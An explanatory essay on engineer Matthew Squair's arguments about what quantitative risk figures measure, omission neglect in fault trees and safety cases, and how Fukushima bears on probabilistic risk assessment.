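# Matthew Squair on uncertainty, black swans and the limits of quantitative risk assessment

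## What Squair says a risk number measures

Matthew Squair is an Australian engineer who works in system safety, where engineers try to find and control the ways that complex systems such as aircraft, railways and power plants can hurt people. He writes the blog Critical Uncertainties and has posted often on the System Safety mailing list at Bielefeld University in Germany. He signs Squair (2016), *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?*, as a chartered engineer with degrees in mechanical and systems engineering. On the mailing list, he has argued that a calculated risk describes what the analyst knows or believes, which can differ a good deal from the danger people actually face. If he is right, the numbers are least trustworthy where analysts know least, most obviously for rare catastrophes.

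### How an analyst arrives at the number

Most of the disputed numbers come from probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which some engineers call quantitative risk assessment. In a PRA, analysts estimate how likely accidents are, and how bad they would be, by combining the probabilities of the events that lead to them.

A hypothetical plant loses its outside electricity supply about once in ten years, and its backup generator fails to start one time in a hundred. If the two failures are unrelated, the plant loses all power 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 times a year, or about once in a thousand years. If a blackout would kill 50 people, the expected loss, which is the probability of a loss times its size, is 0.001 × 50 = 0.05 deaths a year. Real assessments do this with many events, and analysts often lay them out in a fault tree, a diagram that breaks a failure down into the events that could cause it.

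The arithmetic is easy, but someone first has to list the events, estimate the generator's failure rate from a limited number of tests, and decide that the two failures are independent. If a flood cuts the outside supply and drowns the generator at the same time once in 500 years, the blackout rate triples, from 0.001 to about 0.003 a year. An analyst who never thought of floods would still report 0.001. At Fukushima in 2011, an earthquake and the tsunami that followed it took out both kinds of supply. *Unexampled Events, Resilience, and PRA*, an essay that builds on the work of the risk analysts John Garrick and Stanley Kaplan, describes an event as a triple of scenario, likelihood and consequence. An analyst can't assign a likelihood without first identifying the scenario.

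Engineers distinguish three kinds of uncertainty. Aleatory uncertainty comes from chance variation. Even if the generator fails exactly one time in a hundred, nobody can tell whether it will start tonight. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge that more evidence could reduce, such as not knowing whether the true failure rate is one in a hundred or one in thirty. Ontological uncertainty comes from possibilities that nobody has thought to list, often called unknown unknowns, such as the missing flood. Gansch and Adee, researchers at Bosch, apply this division to automated driving and link ontological uncertainty to the incompleteness of models.

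The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's lecture on how PRA treats uncertainty, *Uncertainty and Uncertainties*, has only two kinds, aleatory and epistemic, rather than three. It lists "completeness" under epistemic uncertainty, with doubt about models and parameters, and characterises epistemic uncertainty by subjective probability. The classification matters because a probability can in principle cover an unlisted flood if the flood is one more gap in knowledge, but perhaps not if it is something else.

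The essayist and former trader Nassim Taleb gave surprises of this sort their popular name, black swans. A black swan is a rare, unexpected event that has an extreme impact and looks explainable afterwards. *Learning to Expect the Unexpected* (Taleb, 2004) emphasizes that people concoct explanations after the fact, so the event comes to seem more predictable than it was and they fail to learn from it. The term covers more than ontological uncertainty, since it also includes shocks from events that somebody listed but dismissed as too unlikely to matter.

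Squair's main post on the meaning of risk starts from a more basic question, what kind of thing a probability is. It arrives at similar ideas without using Taleb's term or the three labels.

### The exchange of August 2017

The post is part of an argument about how to define risk. Peter Ladkin, a professor at Bielefeld who often posts to the list, had complained in *Confusion over Risk, Yet Again* (2017) that two international standards define "risk" differently. In IEC 61508, the standard for the safety of electronic control systems, risk is the probability of harm combined with its severity, which is roughly an expected loss. In IEC 62443, the standard for industrial cybersecurity, Ladkin found that risk is a probability alone, a number between zero and one with no units. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists both usages and describes the probability alone as the oldest quantitative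 sense of the word.

Steve Tockey, a software engineer, thought clearer definitions would settle the matter. In the thread *Confusion over Risk, Yet Again*, Tockey (2017) proposed that *risk* is the possibility of unwanted consequences, *probability* measures how likely they are, *severity* measures how harmful they are, and *exposure* combines probability and severity so that people can compare risks. Squair (2017) went through these definitions one at a time in the same thread on 10 August.

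Squair first complained that Tockey's "probability" looked frequentist, as if it meant how often something happens over many trials. He asked what had become of the evidential view, on which a probability expresses how strongly the evidence supports a claim. If he is designing a parachute, the claim that the design contains an error is either true or false, however many trials are run. He can still put a number on how unsure he is about it. He had made a similar point that January, when he wrote that "probability" meant a measure of belief before it became attached to chance. Bev Littlewood, a professor of software engineering in London, told him he was right in *"Safe" and "Unsafe" Languages* (Littlewood, 2017). Littlewood added that engineers can handle such a measure rigorously with Bayesian methods, which treat probabilities as degrees of belief and revise them as evidence comes in.

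Squair therefore does not count certainties as risks. If he jumps without the parachute, he will certainly die, so the jump involves no risk in his sense. He specifies the Nullarbor, a treeless Australian plain, to forestall objections. Tockey agreed, and would call a certainty like this a problem.

Squair also wanted the definition to mention whether anyone cares about the outcome. He does not mind paper cuts, or even a sprained ankle when parachuting, but he does mind breaking his neck. Tockey replied in the thread on 14 August that this was a minor semantic point, because "harm" already implies that somebody cares. If it does, the severity figure includes a value judgement from the start, and Squair seems to have wanted that made explicit. Squair wrote the same day that risk engineering is "hardly immune" to subjective judgement. *Is risk engineering an art?* (Spriggs, 2017) quotes and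 answers that message.

The most important step in Squair's argument for rare catastrophes concerns hazards nobody knows about. Squair's parachute might have a flaw in the release handle that he doesn't know about. He is exposed to the flaw, but his calculation omits it. He concluded that risk, as Tockey defined it, "really expresses our perception of risk, not the actuality", and he called it an observer's internal state. Tockey flatly disagreed, writing that unknown risks have a probability and a severity whether or not anyone perceives them. He said that people *manage* risk by perception, and that the actual risks may be quite different. He gave the example of the Grenfell Tower fire in London two months earlier, where the regulators must have believed that their rules were sufficient.

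Whether Squair or Tockey is right depends on what a "real probability" could be. If a factory turns out thousands of parachutes, some with a bad handle, the share of bad handles is a fact, and Tockey is right that it does not depend on anyone's knowing it. A single design either has the flaw or doesn't, so the only "real" probabilities are 0 and 1, and any number in between has to describe somebody's evidence. A first-of-a-kind reactor looks more like the single design. Squair does overreach when he moves from the *estimate* to risk itself, since the jumper's exposure in his own example is not a state of anyone's mind. But both agree that analysts can only put a figure on hazards they have perceived, which is the point the wider argument depends on.

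At the end of the post, Squair wrote that measuring risk is unlike measuring how far a steel leaf spring bends. The spring bends whether or not anyone measures it, but with risk only the method exists, and it defines what the analyst then claims to measure. He called risk an "operationalism" of something intangible. The term comes from the doctrine in the philosophy of science that a concept means no more than the procedure for measuring it.

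Tockey replied that value is intangible too, and people quantify it in money every time they buy something. This is a good reply, but it works better for some risks than for others. Markets correct prices constantly, and a motor insurer that misjudges the rate of collisions will find out within a year or so. But nobody gets that kind of feedback on a claimed rate of one disaster in ten million years.

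Squair's position also contains a tension. If the method defines the risk, no method can get the risk wrong. Yet a few paragraphs earlier in the same post, he rejects one calculation because "the numbers don't reflect the risk", which only makes sense if the risk exists independently of the method. It is easier to defend the weaker reading that different procedures capture different parts of what people worry about, and that an analyst should say which procedure produced the figure.

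That reading also fits Squair's closing remark that probability is one specific way of making risk measurable and that nobody should assume it is the only one. So he does not reject probability, which he had just used himself on the parachute. His post does not name a rival measure, though others on the list had similar ideas. Ladkin (2016), in *Notions of Risk*, had noted that the probability part of the usual definition often has problems, and had seen suggestions to generalise it into something like a measure of uncertainty.

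Squair had been more definite a few years earlier about what to do with a safety claim in the meantime. In *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, Squair (2014) discussed safety cases, which are documented arguments, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. He wrote that a safety case shows only that the hypothesis is reasonable, not that the system is proven safe, and that others should challenge it with independent methods and evidence before anyone accepts it. He was partly worried about omission neglect, the tendency not to notice what information is missing.

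### Irreversible losses and the dice

Squair's other objection to Tockey was that multiplying probability by severity leads to what he called the "risk = expectation fallacy". The product is the expected loss, which appears in the list as de Moivre's definition of risk, after the eighteenth-century mathematician Abraham de Moivre. Squair thinks this definition fails when a loss is irreversible, and he offered a game to show why.

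In Russian dice, one player rolls a die, and the other shoots him if it lands on six. Squair averaged the faces, (1+2+3+4+5+6)/6 = 3.5, noted that 3.5 is less than 6, and said that "mathematically you're safe", although nobody he knows would play.

The example fails because 3.5 is the average of the labels on the die, which has nothing to do with harm. If 1 were the fatal face, the average would still be 3.5, now above the fatal number, but the danger would be the same. The expected loss is one sixth of what the player loses by dying. Since the game offers no prize, any loss above zero is reason enough to refuse. If there were a prize, a player who values his life at $6 million would face an expected loss of $1 million per roll and should turn down any smaller payment. De Moivre's definition leads to the same conclusion here as Squair's gut feeling.

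Squair's point about irreversibility has better support elsewhere, most simply in repeated play. If each roll of a die carries a one-in-six chance of death, the chance of surviving ten rolls is (5/6)^10, or about 16%. The expected loss on each roll stays the same for anyone who survives to make it.

The difficulty is sharper when the game is played for money. Suppose a roll of one to five increases a player's whole fortune by half, and a six wipes it out. On average a roll multiplies the fortune by 5/6 × 1.5 = 1.25, so anyone who maximises expected money will keep rolling. After ten rolls the average fortune is about nine times what the players started with, but 84% of them have nothing. The entire average comes from the other 16%, who each hold about 58 times their original stake. With more rolls, the average keeps rising while each player's chance of ruin approaches 100%.

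A defender of expected values can blame the scale rather than the averaging, and average something other than money, such as well-being, with ruin counted as enormously bad. This works, but the defender has then conceded most of Squair's point, because engineers usually average deaths or dollars, and those scales give ruin no special weight. Tockey asked "What is the fallacy?" and explained that risk management means reducing probability or severity while watching for new risks that the remedy creates, which is sensible but doesn't address irreversibility.

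The second case does not depend on repetition. One activity kills exactly one person every year, and another has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing 10,000. Both have an expected loss of one death a year. Over fifty years, the first kills fifty people, while the second has a 99.5% chance of killing nobody and a 0.5% chance of killing 10,000 or more. A government might reasonably prefer either one, but it would be odd to call them the same risk.

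The two activities also differ in how far anyone should trust their numbers. People can count the deaths from the first and correct the estimate within a few years, but the second gives them almost nothing to count. If the true chance of disaster were 1 in 1,000 a year, ten times the stated figure, there would still be a 95% chance of fifty years without one. An analyst can therefore learn very little from fifty years without an accident about which figure is right.

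One response is to report the worst case, taken from the tail of the distribution, along with the expected loss. Ladkin (2013), in *"Risk" as discussed in Taleb's books*, took this to be Taleb's central message. Reporting both would distinguish the two activities, whose worst years bring one death and 10,000 deaths. This approach supplements probability. Taleb (2008), in *The Fourth Quadrant*, likewise calls statistics the "logic of science" before warning that it can fool people who apply it mechanically. In Ladkin's description, though, the worst case comes from whatever distribution the analyst considers possible, so it can leave out the flood just as the expected loss did.

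### When the analysis itself may be wrong

A very small probability is hard to check against experience, so its credibility depends on the analysis behind it, and analyses contain mistakes. The theory may be flawed, the model may omit something important, or someone may have made an arithmetic error. People who study global catastrophes have worked out how such mistakes affect small probability estimates. Their reasoning does not appear in Squair's 2017 post, but it supports his suspicion of such numbers much better than the dice example does.

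Suppose an analysis puts the chance of a disaster at 1 in 10 million. Suppose also that analyses of this type are badly wrong one time in a thousand, and that when they are wrong the chance of disaster is 1 in 1,000. The overall chance is the sum of two parts:

(chance the analysis is right × chance of disaster if it is right) + (chance it is wrong × chance of disaster if it is wrong)

The first part is 0.999 × 0.0000001, or about 0.1 in a million. The second is 0.001 × 0.001, or 1 in a million. Together they make about 1.1 in a million, eleven times the stated figure. About nine tenths of the total comes from the possibility of error. Refining the original analysis hardly helps. If the engineers improve the design until the stated chance is 1 in a billion, the total only falls from 1.1 to 1.0 in a million.

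Mistakes can also make an estimate too pessimistic, but the errors do not cancel out, because a stated chance of 1 in 10 million can be too high by at most 1 in 10 million and too low by far more. The effect is large only when the stated chance is very small. Had the analysis given 1 in 100, the same doubts would have changed the answer by less than 0.1 percent of its value. This is a reason to distrust the *very low* figures that PRA can produce for catastrophes, but not PRA in general.

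The natural remedy is a second, independent analysis. If two teams each miss a fatal flaw one time in a thousand and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss it only one time in a million, but unrelated mistakes are hard to guarantee. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) makes this point about intelligence work. Agencies often want at least two independent ways of establishing a fact, but the sources may share a bias unless people fully understand where the uncertainty comes from. One cause the report lists is "conceptual uncertainty", where analysts are not even considering the relevant variables. Two teams with the same training could easily both leave out the flood in this way.

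### The Bayesian objection

The calculation is a little awkward to use as an argument against probability, because it deals with doubt about one probability by adding two more. A Bayesian would say that it should. If probability measures belief, people can assign a probability to anything they are unsure of, including the claim that their own analysis is wrong, and there is no separate category of "uncertainty" that probability can't cover.

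The opposing tradition goes back to 1921, when the economists John Maynard Keynes and Frank Knight each insisted on separating risk from uncertainty, as Sunstein (2024) recounts in *Knightian Uncertainty in the Regulatory Context*. Under Knightian uncertainty, people can imagine the outcomes but cannot assign probabilities to them. For example, they may know that a policy could end in any of five bad ways but know little or nothing about how likely each one is. Writers on policy use "deep uncertainty" more broadly, for situations in which the outcomes, their probabilities or the right model are unknown or disputed. *Risk and uncertainty: A false dichotomy?*, an online essay, takes the Bayesian side and treats the distinction as flawed. On this view, risk and uncertainty differ only in degree, according to how much evidence supports the number.

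Two coins illustrate what "degree" means here. One is known to be fair. The other has an unknown bias, and every bias seems equally likely. Before any toss, the probability of heads is one half for both. If each coin then lands heads ten times in a row, the probability of heads on the next toss is still one half for the fair coin but rises to 11/12 for the other. The initial probabilities were equal but were based on very different amounts of knowledge, and Bayesian mathematics can represent that difference.

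I think this answers the claim that ignorance puts a question beyond probability. It is a weaker reply to Squair, who accepts probability as a measure of belief but objects to what people read into the result. A report that gives only "one half" or "1 in 10 million" leaves out how far the number might move. In the disaster example, changing the chance of a bad analysis from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 moves the total from 0.2 in a million to about 10 in a million, a fiftyfold range, and no test data determined either end of that range.

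Unlisted possibilities are a harder problem for the Bayesian than the coins are. An analyst can reserve some probability for "something nobody has thought of", but evidence counts for or against a hypothesis depending on how well the hypothesis predicts it, and this one predicts nothing in particular. Testing the generator another thousand times will measure its failure rate more precisely, but it won't show whether the analyst reserved too little probability for omitted hazards such as floods. The closest thing to evidence on that is the record of how often earlier analyses left out something that mattered.

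## Experiments and reviews on what safety analyses leave out

Researchers can also show people an incomplete analysis and see whether they notice the gap. Squair relied on experiments of this kind in February 2014, during an argument about safety cases on the System Safety list. Under goal-based regulation, a company decides how to make its system safe and uses a safety case to persuade the regulator, whereas under prescriptive regulation the regulator sets the procedures. Squair admitted that he had "yo-yoed" over safety cases before deciding against them, partly because of omission neglect, the tendency to overlook what is missing. Experiments had shown this with fault trees, and he saw no reason why safety cases, or the diagrams engineers use to set out safety arguments, would be different.

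### The car that would not start

*Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978, reprinted 2012) reports the main experiment, which tested both students and experienced garage mechanics. According to Squair, the three psychologists chose fault trees because these were the main tool of WASH-1400, a large US study of reactor safety. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes the experiment again, including its instructions and results.

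One group of students looked at a diagram of reasons a car might fail to start. It had six main branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief), most with detailed causes underneath, and a seventh labelled "all other problems". The students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures each branch caused. Two other groups did the same using diagrams with three of the six main branches removed.

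Students who saw the full tree attributed 19.5% of failures to the starting system, 14.4% to ignition, 5.1% to mischief and 7.8% to "all other problems". If students who saw the tree without the first three branches had noticed what was missing, they should have attributed the sum of these figures, 46.8%, to "all other problems", but they attributed 14%.

| Group | Branches removed | People | "All other problems" | Should have been |
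|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | none | 93 | 7.8% | |
| Students | starting system, ignition, mischief | 29 | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students | battery, fuel, engine | 26 | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics | none | 13 | 6.0% | |
| Mechanics | starting system, ignition, mischief | 16 | 21.5% | 44.1% |

People gave most of the missing share to the branches they could still see. The battery's share, for example, rose from 26.4% to 43.2% in the first pruned version. A second study repeated the result and also found that people who saw a pruned tree thought starting failures *of any kind* were less likely. This finding matters more for risk assessment, because it means an incomplete diagram can lower the estimate of total danger as well as distort its breakdown.

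The mechanics had about 15 years of experience on average, and Slovic and colleagues describe them as almost as insensitive to the deletions as lay people. Their figures suggest the mechanics were a little more sensitive. In both groups, the three deleted branches accounted for a little under 40% of failures. The students moved about a sixth of that into "other", and the mechanics about two fifths. This comparison is rough because there were only 29 mechanics, but a later experiment in *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* also found that people who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased, though they still did not adjust fully.

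It is less clear why people fail to adjust. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested availability, ambiguity and credibility as explanations. Availability means that people judge how likely a cause is by how easily it comes to mind, which is harder when the cause is not listed. Ambiguous labels could have a similar effect if, for example, someone files a loose ignition wire under "battery". Credibility is whether people believe what the experimenters tell them about the task, which Russo and Kolzow tested by varying how believable their cover story was.

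The credibility explanation is the awkward one for Squair. The 1978 instructions said the chart showed the "major deficiencies" that stop a car from starting, so a trusting student could reasonably conclude that anything missing was minor. If this explains most of the effect, a suspicious reader should notice omissions much better, but suspicion will help less if the missing causes don't come to mind.

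Squair also cites follow-up work from the 2000s by Silvera but doesn't name a paper. David Silvera co-wrote *Debiasing Omission Neglect* (Kardes, Posavac and colleagues, 2006), which appeared in a business journal. Much of the later research on omission neglect concerns shoppers. People who judge one product on its own often overlook how few of the important facts they have. An assessor who reads one safety case at a time is in a similar position, with no fuller version to compare it with.

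### Do critical readers do better?

Patrick Graydon, another member of the list, replied to Squair within hours. He pointed out that the people in these experiments received the fault tree as an aid to some other task, and that nobody asked them to check it the way a regulator or an independent assessor checks a safety case. He called the evidence offered so far "so weak as to be useless" and wanted a serious, systematic study.

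Graydon describes the task correctly. The instructions presented the chart as an aid to thinking and then asked for estimates. Squair replied the next day that the effect had persisted when the researchers asked experts to review the tree, but those experts were mechanics who did the same estimating task as the students. Their results show that expertise alone is not enough, but leave open what experts would catch if someone told them to look for gaps.

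Squair's better reply cited a 2006 review of real safety cases, which he said had found omitted evidence in all three it examined. In that review, *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, Greenwell, Knight and colleagues started from eight publicly available safety arguments and picked three that non-specialists could follow. The first argued that a layer of Opalinus Clay in Switzerland could safely hold radioactive waste for at least ten million years. The second supported a plan to let aircraft over Europe fly with less vertical distance between them. The third was a preliminary study for a single safety case covering all European airspace. Two of the authors read each argument separately, marked the reasoning they thought faulty, then agreed on a joint list.

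Squair's count is right. The joint list has one omission of key evidence in the vertical-separation case and two in each of the others. He also describes the faults accurately. In the clay case, a panel of experts chose which uncertain scenarios to analyse, but the argument did not list any they had rejected. The whole-airspace argument did not consider interactions between regions, such as a controller handing an aircraft over to a neighbouring region. Each region could follow its own rules while the system as a whole broke them. The reviewers called this fault "fallacious composition", which is a type of omission of key evidence in their taxonomy, so Squair can fairly count it.

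He had less support for presuming that a regulator had reviewed and approved all three. Both airspace cases were preliminary, and Greenwell and colleagues caution that they do not necessarily reflect final engineering standards. The reviewers also read only the argument diagrams for those two, nine pages for one and two for the other, so some of the missing evidence may have been in the surrounding text.

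Omitting evidence is also different from omitting a hazard. The clay experts may have had good reasons for rejecting scenarios but not recorded them. Of the faults Squair mentions, only the handover between regions closely resembles the flood that nobody put in the fault tree. Omissions made up only 5 of the 45 faults on the three lists. The reviewers more often found reasons that did not support the claim. For example, three of the four reasons given for believing that the design of the flight-crew training was valid were only that someone had specified parts of the programme. The clay case, which both reviewers found the most compelling, is the exception, because its only two faults were omissions.

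Reviewer A found four of the five omissions, and reviewer B found only the fifth. There are probably few faults left to find when two people working separately catch mostly the same ones, but with no overlap, the number that both missed could be large. Five omissions are far too few for an estimate, and the reviewers differed on other types of fault as well. Still, they were looking for bad reasoning, as Graydon had asked, and both overlooked omissions that they later agreed were there.

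The computer scientist Lorenzo Strigini had already suggested why this might happen. In *Engineering Judgement in Reliability and Safety and Its Limits* (1996), he reviewed the psychology of expert judgement and concluded that experts are probably fairly reliable at finding errors in a design or analysis, because they pick up cues well when something is wrong. But a missing branch may leave no cue, so to notice it the expert has to remember what complete analyses of similar systems include and what people typically forget. That memory helps least with a new kind of system. Strigini's example of an omission that is hard to notice comes from research by Slovic's group, so his paper suggests a mechanism for Squair's claim but doesn't test it independently.

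### Safety cases and prescriptive rules

Graydon's second objection was that the experiments, even if relevant, would not count against safety cases in particular. People also present information to a regulator under prescriptive regulation, and they can frame it in ways that hide what is missing. Squair did not dispute this, but replied that the question should be how likely it is "that we don't know that we have a problem in either regime, and why". His reply concedes that the problem is not specific to safety cases and makes a broader claim about every method of review, which fits his evidence better than his original complaint did.

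The two systems also overlap in practice. Les Chambers, an engineer in the same discussion, had written a safety case for an underground railway in Asia because the prescriptive standards there required one. Accident records do not show which system works better. A few days before Squair joined the discussion, Nancy Leveson, an MIT professor and prominent critic of safety cases, noted that Britain's good workplace safety record began at least a century before safety cases did. She also pointed to SUBSAFE, the US submarine safety programme, which has an excellent record without them. But she warned in the same message that accident rates depend on many things besides regulations, and her warning applies to SUBSAFE too.

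Squair's one argument specifically about safety cases was that the people who write them are advocates. He traced this to the inquiry into the Piper Alpha oil platform disaster, which proposed that companies develop safety cases the way they develop business cases. He asked why engineers did not call the document a "risk case", as he said the "Hadden enquiry" had suggested. He meant Charles Haddon-Cave's inquiry into the loss of an RAF Nimrod over Afghanistan in 2006. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) describes how leaking fuel met an exposed hot pipe and started a fire that killed all 14 people on board.

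Squair cites nothing that measures whether people who have to argue for safety leave out more than manufacturers who fill in forms under prescriptive rules. It's plausible that people arguing for safety look less hard for danger, but the manufacturers filling in forms want approval just as much.

### Arguing that the system is unsafe

Squair said that he would trust safety cases more if they always underwent "pitiless non-advocate reviews", and more still if their authors had to argue that the system was *unsafe*. When Graydon asked how that would work, Squair cited the philosopher Karl Popper's view that science advances through disconfirming evidence, and suggested three ways to look for it. An organisation can set up a red team, a group whose only job is to find a weakness. Analysts listing hazards can use a technique such as TRIZ, a method of inventive problem-solving, to ask how they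 would make the system fail. Testers can choose tests that will break the system, whether or not the conditions are reasonable, and compare the results with the engineers' predictions.

All of these change what people look for. In the hypothetical plant with one outside supply and one backup generator, a reviewer working down the fault tree will check whether the generator fails one time in a hundred. A red team told to black out the plant will look for one event that cuts both supplies, such as a flood. Slovic and colleagues mention a real failure of this type at the Browns Ferry reactor in Alabama, where a single fire damaged all five emergency core cooling systems because nobody had kept their control cables apart.

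There are also less hostile remedies. Strigini's account implies that reviewers would do better with a record of what people usually forget, and researchers have been compiling such records. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) classifies defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a safety argument. Review is also expensive because it is done by hand and requires scarce expertise. *Automatically Detecting Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, by Yuan, Manandhar and colleagues, proposes software to help. But a checklist or a program can only look for kinds of omission that somebody has already described, so both are weakest against ontological uncertainty.

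Squair never answered the other half of Graydon's question, which was how anyone decides that a system is good enough. Graydon agreed that trying to find every way a system is dangerous is a good way to find dangers, but at some point somebody has to approve the system or reject it. He compared arguing that a system is safe to showing that there is no Ferrari in his bedroom. He could list every space big enough to hold one and report that he had found nothing there. A safety argument would likewise describe how engineers had looked for hazards and their causes and dealt with what they found, which sounded to him like the standard guidance for writing a safety case.

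The comparison is slightly too reassuring, because Graydon knows how big a Ferrari is and therefore which spaces he can skip, while assessors have no such knowledge about a hazard nobody has thought of. How much a fruitless search should reassure them depends on how likely it was to find a flaw if one existed. Suppose assessors believe there is a 20% chance that a design contains a serious undiscovered flaw. If a red team would find such a flaw 70% of the time and finds nothing, the chance falls to (0.2 × 0.3) / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8), or about 7%. If the team would find the flaw only 30% of the time, the chance falls only to about 15%.

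A regulator who wants to rely on red teams needs to know how often they succeed. One way to find out is to plant flaws in a safety case and count how many the reviewers catch. Greenwell and colleagues planned a similar test, a controlled trial of whether the taxonomy helped students and professional engineers pick out the fallacious arguments from a set more accurately. Squair's posts cite no results from it. Even a good score could overstate a team's ability, because researchers can only plant flaws they have thought of, and the team may be much worse at finding others. The regulator would still have to decide whether a 7% chance of a serious flaw is acceptable, which depends on what the flaw could do.

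## Fukushima as a test of the argument

The Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, on Japan's Pacific coast, kept its cooling pumps and most of its emergency power where a large tsunami could flood them. Its owner and its regulator left this uncorrected for forty years. The accident of March 2011 shows what official safety analysis missed at a real plant, but it is less clear how much calculated probabilities were to blame.

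In *John Downer's "Disowning Fukushima"*, Squair (2013) recommended the work of Downer, a researcher at the University of Bristol, to anyone who manages technological risk. He wrote nothing there about the accident itself, and searches found no other post of his about it. Downer (2013) asks in *Disowning Fukushima* why nuclear risk assessments keep their credibility after disasters. Downer's paper is the closest available source for Squair's view, though Squair's recommendation does not mean he endorses every step of it.

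### The wave and the warnings

The earthquake of 11 March had a magnitude of 9.0 and destroyed all six power lines from the grid to the plant. The three reactors that were running shut down automatically, but their fuel kept producing heat that had to be removed. Emergency diesel generators started and powered the cooling systems. According to *Why Fukushima Was Preventable*, Acton and Hibbs's (2012) report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, the tsunami arrived about 45 minutes after the earthquake and wrecked the seawater pumps. These pumps cooled most of the generators and carried the reactors' heat to the sea. Eleven of the twelve generators in service failed. The water also ruined the batteries of two reactors and the equipment workers could have used to connect outside power. Over the next three days, all three reactors lost cooling and their fuel melted.

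The plant was licensed on the assumption that no tsunami would exceed 3.1 metres, the height that a Chilean earthquake had produced on that coast in 1960. The owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), put the seawater pumps at 4 metres above sea level and the main buildings at 10. In 2002 it raised the assumed height to 5.7 metres, using a new method from the Japan Society of Civil Engineers, and the regulator did not review the change. The 2011 wave was 13.1 metres high just before landfall, according to computer reconstructions. It then ran up the slope to 14 or 15 metres in many places and more than 17 in a few.

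Other sources give different heights. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Fukushima, risk, and probability* (2011) gives a range of 30 to 46 feet, or about 9 to 14 metres. Woody Epstein, a nuclear risk analyst then at the Tokyo Institute of Technology, suspected in *A PRA Practioner looks at the Great East Japan Earthquake and Tsunami* (2011) that the wave was no higher than 10 metres and that water trapped behind the seawall and squeezed between buildings had left the higher marks. He also noticed that TEPCO had a motive to report a big wave, because it was arguing that it would not have to pay compensation for an unforeseeable disaster. Some of the disagreement comes from confusing the wave's height at sea with the height the water reached on land. All of these figures are far above 5.7 metres.

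Geologists had found layers of sediment showing that massive tsunamis had flooded the region about once every thousand years, most recently in 869. In 2008 TEPCO simulated a repeat of the 869 earthquake, and the preliminary results reportedly showed a 9-metre tsunami reaching a height of more than 15 metres onshore. TEPCO doubted the simulations and planned to pursue them with the civil engineers, but apparently never did. It told the regulator about the simulations on 7 March 2011, four days before the accident.

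### A black swan or a neglected warning

The president of the Federation of American Scientists proposed in its *President Message* that the accident was a black swan, but added that it should not have come as a surprise. Pielke (2011) similarly found that the disaster seemed to fit Taleb's definition, but called it "a black swan of our own making" because senior engineers had known about the design flaw for years.

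The term "black swan" fits the earthquake better than the flood. In January 2011 an official Japanese research body repeated its forecast of a 99% chance of a magnitude 7.5 earthquake within thirty years off Miyagi, the region of the epicentre. The earthquake that struck was magnitude 9.0, which releases almost 180 times as much energy, and its size surprised seismologists. But a smaller earthquake could also have endangered the plant. TEPCO had simulated a repeat of the 869 earthquake, which researchers put at magnitude 8.3, and the simulated tsunami flooded the plant. Fukushima is therefore weak evidence about ontological uncertainty, because someone had already identified and modelled this hazard.

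The second reading is that the knowledge existed and the institutions failed to use it. Acton and Hibbs defend this reading at length. In *The Fukushima accident was preventable*, Synolakis and Kânoğlu also conclude that the accident was avoidable and that it followed a gross underestimate of the earthquake the plant had to allow for. The best evidence comes from plants whose owners had prepared. At Tokai, about 100 miles south, the owner had built a wall around two pits that held seawater pumps but had finished sealing only one pit. The tsunami flooded the unsealed pit and knocked out one generator's pump. The sealed pit stayed dry, which saved the pumps for two more generators. In Taiwan, the Chinshan plant had essentially the same design as two of the Fukushima reactors, but it stood 12 metres above the sea, with spare generators at 22 metres and water reservoirs at 62 metres.

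Acton and Hibbs write that good practice "might" have predicted the scale of the disaster, and explain that they avoided "would" because hazards are difficult to predict. They are more confident that stronger defences would have saved the plant, and the pit that stayed dry at Tokai supports this.

### Forty years at one in a thousand

If a tsunami of this kind arrives once in 1,000 years on average, and each year is independent of the last, the chance of at least one in forty years is 1 − 0.999^40, or about 3.9%. The first reactor started operating in March 1971, forty years before the tsunami. Epstein read three geological studies, published between 2001 and 2007, that implied one large tsunami every 800 to 1,100 years. Those rates give a forty-year chance of 3.6% to 4.9%.

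Downer reports that an often-cited estimate before 2011 was one severe accident per reactor in 100,000 years, or 0.04% over forty years. The chance of a large tsunami was about a hundred times greater. A large tsunami in the region would not necessarily have overwhelmed the plant. In 2011 the wave reached 13.1 metres at Fukushima Daiichi, but only 9 metres at its sister plant 12 kilometres to the south and 1 metre at Iwaki, 40 kilometres south. But even if only one in ten of these tsunamis would have overwhelmed the plant, the risk of a severe accident was still about ten times the quoted estimate.

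Expected loss, the measure Squair distrusts, would have been good enough here. Acton and Hibbs put the cost of the cleanup at tens or hundreds of billions of dollars. If it is $100 billion, a 3.9% chance of incurring it is an expected loss of $3.9 billion, or $390 million if only one such tsunami in ten would flood the plant. After a storm flooded the Blayais nuclear plant in 1999, France improved the flood protection of all nineteen of its nuclear stations for 110 million euros. A simple calculation using the geologists' rate would therefore have been enough to show that Fukushima needed better protection and that the protection was worth paying for.

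TEPCO chose its design height using the civil engineers' method of 2002, in which analysts took historical tsunamis, simulated variations on them and designed for the worst water level, without estimating how often it would occur. Epstein writes that TEPCO repeatedly delayed a PRA of flooding because it considered the study too expensive and a low priority. According to the National Research Council's *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2014), no rule required Japanese plants to have PRAs before the accident. Defenders of PRA can fairly reply that TEPCO had not applied it to tsunami flooding.

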